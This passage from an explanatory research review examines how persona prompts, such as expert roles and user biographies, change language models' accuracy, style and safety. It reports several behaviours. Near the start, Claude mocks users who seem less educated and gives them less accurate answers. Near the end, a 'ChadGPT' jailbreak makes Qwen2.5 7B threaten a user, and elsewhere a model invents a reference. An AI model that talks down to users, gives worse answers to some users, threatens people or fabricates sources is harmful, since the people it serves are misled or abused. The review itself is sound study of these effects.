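These results fit the hypothesis only loosely, because the biography describes the reader, and a good teacher would still answer a beginner correctly. Two details look like matching. Some of Claude's replies parodied a user's supposed dialect, and about 44% of the annotated refusals to less educated users used condescending or mocking language. Another detail points to the later training. Claude sometimes told users that a question was outside their experience and that it didn't want to mislead them, while giving other users the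 correct answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that human raters who know little about a topic reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and that models therefore learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem uninformed.

The biographies were mostly machine-written, and the researchers acknowledge that these biographies may be caricatures. Real users rarely introduce themselves this way, but an assistant that remembers earlier conversations could gather the same information without being told.

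### Asking for an expert

If signs of low skill can make answers worse, an expert persona such as "you are an expert cardiologist" might make them better. Expert personas are the easiest form of conditioning to apply. Questions with known answers are the best test of them, because a grader's taste can't affect the result.

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions with four families of models. The roles covered eight fields of expertise and six kinds of personal relationship. Adding a role to the prompt didn't improve performance. Some roles helped in some settings, but the researchers conclude that the effect of any one role may be largely random.

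In a larger test, reported in *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found small gains in some cases. They gave nine open-weight models, with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters, 21,575 questions on facts, reasoning and mathematics, divided into 27 tasks. Some expert personas were the same for a whole task, such as "an expert in biology". Another model wrote the others to suit each question, at one of three levels of detail, such as an expert in history, ancient history or Minoan civilization.

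Depending on the model and type of expert, personas either helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Llama 3.1 70B did best with experts of medium detail, which improved its results on 37% of the tasks and worsened them on none. The most detailed experts worsened Gemma 2 27B's results on 22% of the tasks and improved them on 11%. With all the models pooled, experts written for each question gave significant gains, especially the more detailed ones. Fixed experts gave a small gain that wasn't statistically significant.

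Some of the gain from detailed expert personas may come from the hints they contain. A persona such as "an expert in properties of the ceiling function" indicates which idea the problem depends on. A test that gave the same words as a plain topic heading, without the claim of expertise, would separate the effect of the hint from the effect of the claim.

Accuracy also rose, on average, with the education level that the prompt gave the model. The scale had six levels, from "uneducated" to graduate, and each increase of one level added about 0.7 percentage points, or 3.5 points over the whole scale. Each level of specialisation added 0.8 points, and moving from an unrelated field to a related one, or from a related one to the right one, added 0.2. These effects are in the direction that conditioning predicts, but they are small. Only the largest Llama and Gemma models became more accurate with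 education level on many tasks.

Irrelevant details did more damage. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also told models "your name is Gustavo" or "your favorite color is green", and accuracy sometimes fell by almost 30 points. Depending on the model and the kind of detail, these details significantly lowered accuracy on 14% to 59% of the tasks. Part of this comes from counting the worst of twelve names or six colours for each task. If each name or colour had an independent 2.5% chance of seeming to cause a significant drop, about a quarter of the tasks would show one by luck for names, and about one in seven for colours. Luck can't explain 59%, though, and the average effect of these details in the pooled analysis was also significantly negative.

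A name carries almost no information about skill at algebra, so it should barely affect an ideal imitator's answers. If models respond strongly to names, any measured effect of the word "expert" may also have little to do with expertise. Telling models to ignore irrelevant details, or asking for a plain answer and then a revision in character, helped the models with at least 70 billion parameters and made the smaller ones worse.

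In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that expert personas reduced accuracy, whereas the other two studies had found little change or small gains. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. For example, Mistral 7B correctly found the probability that two dice total at least 3 without a persona, but with a mathematician's persona it counted nine ways of rolling less than 3, when there is only one.

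### Answers that sound more expert

Personas make a clearer difference when answers are open-ended and have to be graded. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, compared four prompts on 1,140 questions covering 38 expert roles and six domains. GPT-4o mini answered every question with no role, with a general expert instruction, with a detailed role chosen by the similarity of its text to the question, and with a role that another model picked from a similarity-based shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 then graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without knowing which prompt had produced them. The table shows the scores for four of these qualities and the reported average for all six.

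| Prompt | Accuracy | Expertise depth | Clarity | Safety | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 | 4.390 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 | 4.373 |
| Role chosen by similarity | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 | 4.78 | 4.349 |
| Role chosen by similarity, then by a model | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 | 4.382 |

The averages hardly differ because the answers gained depth but lost clarity. Accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. Role prompts also made the answers longer, with more caveats and specialist terms.

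Whether this is an improvement depends on the question. On 850 questions that asked for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, answers scored 4.403 with the best-chosen role and 4.376 without a role. On 284 questions that asked for an explanation, such as how raising interest rates brings down inflation, answers scored 4.319 with a role and 4.435 without one. Roles helped in medicine and psychology but hurt in finance, law, science and technology. The questions were synthetic and only one model answered them, but the trade-off between depth and clarity appeared with every kind of role prompt.

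In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same tradeoff in real user requests. They collected conversations in which a user had given the model a role, and wrote two versions of each request, one with the role and one without. Both versions contained the same constraints that a program could check, such as a word limit, a required ending or a ban on commas. A simulated user then continued each conversation for three to five turns. The table shows how the scores of five of the eight models changed when the role was present, in percentage points of each scale.

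| Model | Expert depth | Correctness in the field | Avoiding unsupported specifics | Following the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | +19.3 | +9.1 | −0.7 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | +1.0 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −1.0 | −17.0 |

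All eight models scored 17 to 30 points lower on following constraints when given a role. This is the largest and most consistent effect in any of the persona studies, and a program measured it, so it doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. Conditioning could explain the drop. Real cardiologists' guidelines contain commas and don't end with a fixed phrase, so a model that writes more like a cardiologist would be more likely to break artificial rules about such things. Ji and colleagues didn't test this, and a simpler possibility is that the role competes with the constraints for the model's attention.

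The gains in depth are based on a language model's grades on a checklist. The researchers wrote each checklist from the request without the role, so both versions were graded on the same questions, and the gains remained after controlling for length. The simulated user reacted to what the model wrote, so the two conversations diverged after the first message, and the differences can't be attributed to the role alone.

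### Why expert personas change so little

One reason may be that later training has already set the assistant to answer as well as it can. The example of the careful and careless programmers shows why that would matter. Suppose a cue multiplies the odds of one kind of author over the other by ten. The table gives the chance that the next function is wrong, depending on the probability the model assigned to a careful author before the cue.

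| Chance of a careful author before the cue | No cue | Cue for a careful author | Cue for a careless author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a plain imitator) | 30% | 14% | 46% |
| 95% (an assistant with a high default) | 12% | 10% | 24% |

The cue for a careful author more than halves the plain imitator's error rate but lowers the assistant's by only two points. An equally strong cue in the opposite direction doubles the assistant's error rate. This fits much of the evidence. A biography of an uneducated user lowered accuracy in all three models, while expert personas rarely raised it by much.

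This explanation doesn't fit all the results. In the study by Ji and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained less depth from a role than the Qwen models did, as one would expect if stronger assistants had higher defaults. But Llama 3.3, the oldest model in the table, also gained almost nothing. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by giving the same prompts to a base model and its finished version to see whether the gain from "expert" shrinks.

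The word "expert" in a prompt may also lead a model to imitate a style of writing more than a level of skill. In the training text, people who announce their expertise tend to use technical terms, headings and caveats, whether or not they are right. The grand titles that GPT-3.5 continued with generalities were also announcements of expertise. If this explanation is correct, an expert persona should change the style of the answers but have little effect on accuracy on questions with known answers, which is roughly what the researchers found.

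Hu and colleagues tested part of this by comparing a matching expert with random personas. For Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, the matching expert generally beat a random one in its own field, so the content of the role mattered somewhat. But most expert personas lowered that model's overall score across all fields. In two other models, trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, every persona, whatever its subject, raised the scores for reasoning, coding and science, and a matching expert had no clear advantage over a random one. The researchers conclude that the longer prompt, more than the expertise, triggered the reasoning these models had learned in training.

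This last result matters for earlier reports of gains because a study that compares an expert persona only with no persona can't separate the effect of expertise from that of a longer prompt. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also reviewed 21 earlier papers and found that some never tested a prompt without a persona and that 15 tested only OpenAI's models.

A third possible explanation for the gains from personas is the grader. Hu and colleagues reported gains in five of eight categories of MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers a language model scores out of ten. Scores rose by 0.65 points for extracting information and 0.60 for science and technology, but fell by 0.65 for coding. In their example from the writing category, an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report scored 7 without a persona and 9 with one. The second email was longer and listed what the supervisor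 should check, which is arguably better, but writing it took no skill that the model didn't already have.

Their explanation is that personas help with behaviour learned in later training, such as tone and format, and hurt knowledge learned in pretraining. This division is plausible but partly fitted to the results. They list reasoning among the abilities personas can damage, yet the reasoning category improved, which they attribute to structured formatting.

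Graders don't reward everything about a persona. In the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the expert answers lower for clarity and no higher for accuracy. But a grader that checks nothing outside the answer can mistake confident detail for knowledge. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a model asked to write a guideline on heart failure added expert detail when given the role of a cardiologist, but it also invented a reference.

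Most of the benefit of expert personas disappears on tests with known answers, which don't depend on a grader's judgement. This is good evidence against a large gain in skill. It doesn't settle how much of the rest of the benefit graders report comes from a style that readers value and how much from grader error. Blind marking by human specialists who check the claims would help to settle this, but none of these studies used it. The tests with known answers and the random personas favour the explanation that "expert" mostly changes the manner of the answer. A likely reason why even a well-chosen role adds little skill is that the model's default skill is already high.

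These results neither confirm nor refute the theory of conditioning. The models in the persona studies had been instruction-tuned, and most had also been trained with human feedback or reinforcement learning, so they no longer sample from a plain imitator's distribution. Prompts, including the word "expert", are also only loosely linked to quality, so a weak result from one is little evidence about a model trained with reliable labels for the top 1% of its data. The Codex experiment is more relevant because Codex was trained only to predict text and code.

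### Honesty, refusals and harm under a persona

Few studies measure whether a persona changes honesty or harm as well as accuracy, and those that do use narrow measures. Ji and colleagues counted the citations, statistics, names and quotations that an answer asserted without support. With a persona, six of the eight models did worse on this measure and two did slightly better, and no model changed by more than 2.5 points, although the abstract states that personas increase such material. The grader did not check facts, so a true but unsupported statistic counted against an answer just as a false one did. The study is therefore weak evidence that personas slightly increase fabrication.

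In the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, the grader's safety score rose from 4.69 to 4.81 with the best-chosen role but fell to 4.63 with the general expert instruction. Advice written in the role of a cardiologist would include warnings to see a doctor, so the score may partly measure how cautious the writing is, and it can't show whether the advice would have harmed anyone.

Hu and colleagues gave models the persona of a safety monitor and measured how often they refused harmful requests. On JailbreakBench, a collection of attacks on models' safety training, refusals rose from 53.2% to 70.9% with a long description of the monitor, and by about half as much with a very short one. The researchers overstate this result when they call persona prompts the most effective way to manage jailbreaks. Nearly three attacks in ten still succeeded, and a monitor that refused every request, including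 harmless ones, would score 100%.

In one of their examples, a persona worked in the opposite direction. The attacker told Qwen2.5 7B to become "ChadGPT", a character free of all restrictions, and the model began to threaten the user. With the safety monitor's persona in place, it refused. In the terms of the courier example, the attacker and the operator conditioned on different kinds of driver. The outcome depended on which instruction the model had been trained to weigh more heavily, which varies between models. Models with more training on operators' instructions gained more safety from the monitor persona but also lost more accuracy from expert personas. The models trained on R1's reasoning refused nothing under any persona, apparently because that training had erased their earlier safety training.

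None of these studies ran the experiment closest to the theory's concern, which would ask for greater and greater expertise and count how often a bad event B occurs at each step. Their expert personas ask for nothing beyond what a good specialist does. A researcher could start with the Codex set-up, putting zero to ten correct solutions before each task, on a base model and on its finished version, and counting security flaws as well as failed tests. If skill matching holds, the flaws should become rarer along with the failures, unless they are of a kind that good programmers also write.
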